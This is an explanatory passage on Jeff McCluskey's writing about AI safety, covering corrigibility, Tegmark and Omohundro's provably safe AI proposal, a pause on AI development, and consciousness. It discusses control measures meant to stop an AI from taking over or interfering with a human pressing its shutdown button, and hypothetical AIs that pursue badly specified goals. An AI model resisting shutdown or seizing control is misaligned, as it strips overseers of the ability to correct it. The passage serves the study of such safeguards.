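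In July 2025, on the Bayesian Investor Blog, McCluskey considered a more radical version of this worry, the economist Scott Sumner's claim that an unaligned AI would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. Sumner argued that an unaligned AI built by Nazis would have more empathy for Jews than one that shared Nazi values. McCluskey called this partly right, but thought it probably depended on contradictions within the Nazi moral system. He believes that people extend moral concern to others largely by resolving conflicts among their own principles, so an AI with a consistent set of bad values might have no such conflicts to resolve.

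Corrigibility would help with Tegmark's example, since an AI that only wanted to do what its principal wanted would report that it could find no souls and ask what to do next. Corrigibility needs someone competent in charge, so it would not help in McCluskey's relativity example, where the only person who could correct the AI is dead. McCluskey acknowledged that he had no good answer to whose corrections an AI should accept, and he presented corrigibility as a temporary strategy until smarter minds could evaluate longer-term ones.

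By January 2026 McCluskey was more ambitious about corrigibility. Harms himself doubts that it will work for a superintelligence, because a preschooler can't really vet an adult's plans. McCluskey replied in *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (Bayesian Investor Blog, 2026) that the preschooler's alternatives are worse, since a preschooler would hardly do better at training an AI to share the right values. He also compared the AI to a car mechanic, whose advice a customer can take without following the reasoning if they trust the mechanic's honesty. He argued that as the AI learns what its principal wants, it needs fewer instructions, until it probably becomes indistinguishable from an AI that shares the principal's values. He labelled all this speculation, with a mix of medium and low confidence.

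One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* thought McCluskey had misunderstood corrigibility. The reader argued that a corrigible AI does what its principal *means*, and will go ahead with a plan it expects the principal to regret if the principal insists after a warning. McCluskey replied that, with superhuman help, what most people mean will converge with what they want. He conceded that the AI would need some instructions, but not continuing ones. The reader also thought that as an AI's plans grow more complex, errors in its understanding of the principal would become harder to find, just when corrections matter most.

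Another reader imagined rival governments or tech billionaires, each with an obedient superintelligence. The AIs would be no wiser or more moral than their owners, who might not want humanity to die out but would also not want to lose. This objection seems more serious, because making the AIs more obedient would not answer it. McCluskey had mostly put it outside the scope of the post. In 2024 he had said that the strategy depends on most of the leading AI companies being run by competent, "non-villainous" people who will negotiate a way to share power. Unlike Harms, he did not expect one AI to become able to conquer all the others, so he didn't think the plan required a single saintly ruler.

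### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark has argued for a kind of safety that doesn't depend on trusting an AI's character. In September 2023, he published *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* with Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had earlier written a classic paper on why AIs with different goals would all seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources. McCluskey responded within weeks in *Provably Safe AI* (2023), on the Bayesian Investor Blog, and said *Provably Safe Systems* had convinced him that the strategy was plausible.

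The proposal starts with trustworthy AIs that can find and verify mathematical proofs, and with a list of safety properties that people want every AI to have. Developers still train neural networks, because nothing else learns as well, but they don't deploy them. They use interpretability tools, which analyse a network's inner workings, to extract what it has learned and rewrite it as more traditional software. The proof-finding AIs then try to prove that this software has the required properties. Finally, any hardware powerful enough to run advanced AI must be built so that it provably runs only software proven to have these properties.

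The plan relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, which Omohundro discussed in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023). People could accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the much simpler program that checks it. According to bgold's LessWrong post *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a larger group described a broader family of such strategies as "Guaranteed Safe AI" in May 2024.

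McCluskey's intuition was that leading AIs are too complex for anyone to prove much about them, and he was pessimistic about anything more powerful than GPT-4. But he admitted he had no strong argument for this, and he thought the subject important enough to justify pursuing some strategies that might turn out to be impossible. This was a slight change of emphasis from 2018, when he warned, about a different paper in Yampolskiy's collection, that researchers who focus too much on mathematically provable security can lose sight of the most important questions.

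McCluskey was most bothered by training, because developers have to run a neural network to train it, before anyone has proved anything about it. That seems to conflict with the rule that powerful hardware runs only provably safe software. One solution might be to prove that no information about the network can leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety. McCluskey had no idea how to build that, though he wasn't willing to bet that GPT-7 couldn't. He also thought Tegmark and Omohundro underestimated the burden on developers, who could no longer test an unsafe network to find out why its proof had failed.

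Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with proofs of fairly basic properties, such as a refusal to help terrorists spread viruses, but McCluskey wanted to start with limits on an AI's ability to take over the world, specifically a proof that it won't interfere with a human pressing a button to shut it down. He liked their suggestion that an AI should need a supply of cryptographic coins to use computing power, because it would then stop unless the people issuing the coins cooperated.

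Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way. McCluskey thought this went a bit too far. He said it would be reasonable if people asked for exactly the properties they need and had unlimited computing power to search for proofs, but he considered it much more likely that they would ask for the wrong properties. A missing proof doesn't show that a system is dangerous if they ask for too much, and an unsafe system can pass if they ask for too little. The souls example is a version of the same problem, since a proof that an AI will pursue its goal doesn't help if the goal is badly specified.

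McCluskey thought the strategy had something like a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world coordinated to require it, but he found it hard to see how that coordination would happen. In January 2026 he again mentioned provably safe AI, as a good alternative to corrigibility, but called its feasibility a "long-shot".

McCluskey already found the progress in automated theorem proving impressive in 2023. But proofs about ordinary software support only part of the plan. Nobody has defined harmful manipulation as exactly as programmers can define a crash. Tegmark and Omohundro also want to turn neural networks into ordinary software. Proofs about ordinary software don't show that anyone can do that translation, nor do they address McCluskey's objection about training.

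### A pause in AI development

In March 2023 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to creating more powerful AI. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A week later McCluskey wrote *Pause AI Development?* (2023) on the Bayesian Investor Blog. He didn't mention the letter, but he did criticize an article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky had argued that the letter didn't go far enough.

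McCluskey liked the basic idea of a pause but was "quite dissatisfied" with every specific plan he could think of. He saw little hope of a good agreement unless leading AI researchers thought a pause was necessary and helped write the rules. Researchers were biased, but he thought politicians were at least as biased and understood the risks less well. For the next few months at least, he wanted people to ask the researchers what evidence would persuade them to stop and what they were doing to look for it.

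Tegmark and Omohundro's paper made him "a wee bit more optimistic" about regulation that October, and he went back to thinking that a full ban on developing powerful AI would be overkill. He expected that requiring insurers to see proofs of safety before covering the use of advanced chips would cause a pause of perhaps one to ten years. He didn't know whether the pause would end because the proofs succeeded or because governments could no longer enforce the rules. His review of Yudkowsky and Soares shows that by 2025 he was again willing to consider a shutdown.

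### Consciousness

Tegmark thinks a machine could be conscious. In September 2017, soon after *Life 3.0* came out, McCluskey reviewed a book about consciousness by the neuroscientist Adrian Owen in *Into the Gray Zone*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog. Owen used brain scans to show that a modest fraction of patients whom doctors had classified as vegetative could answer yes-or-no questions and showed signs of following the plots of films. McCluskey suspected that Owen was mostly right to call these patients conscious, but thought Owen had no special insight into what "conscious" means. The review does not discuss whether machines could be conscious.
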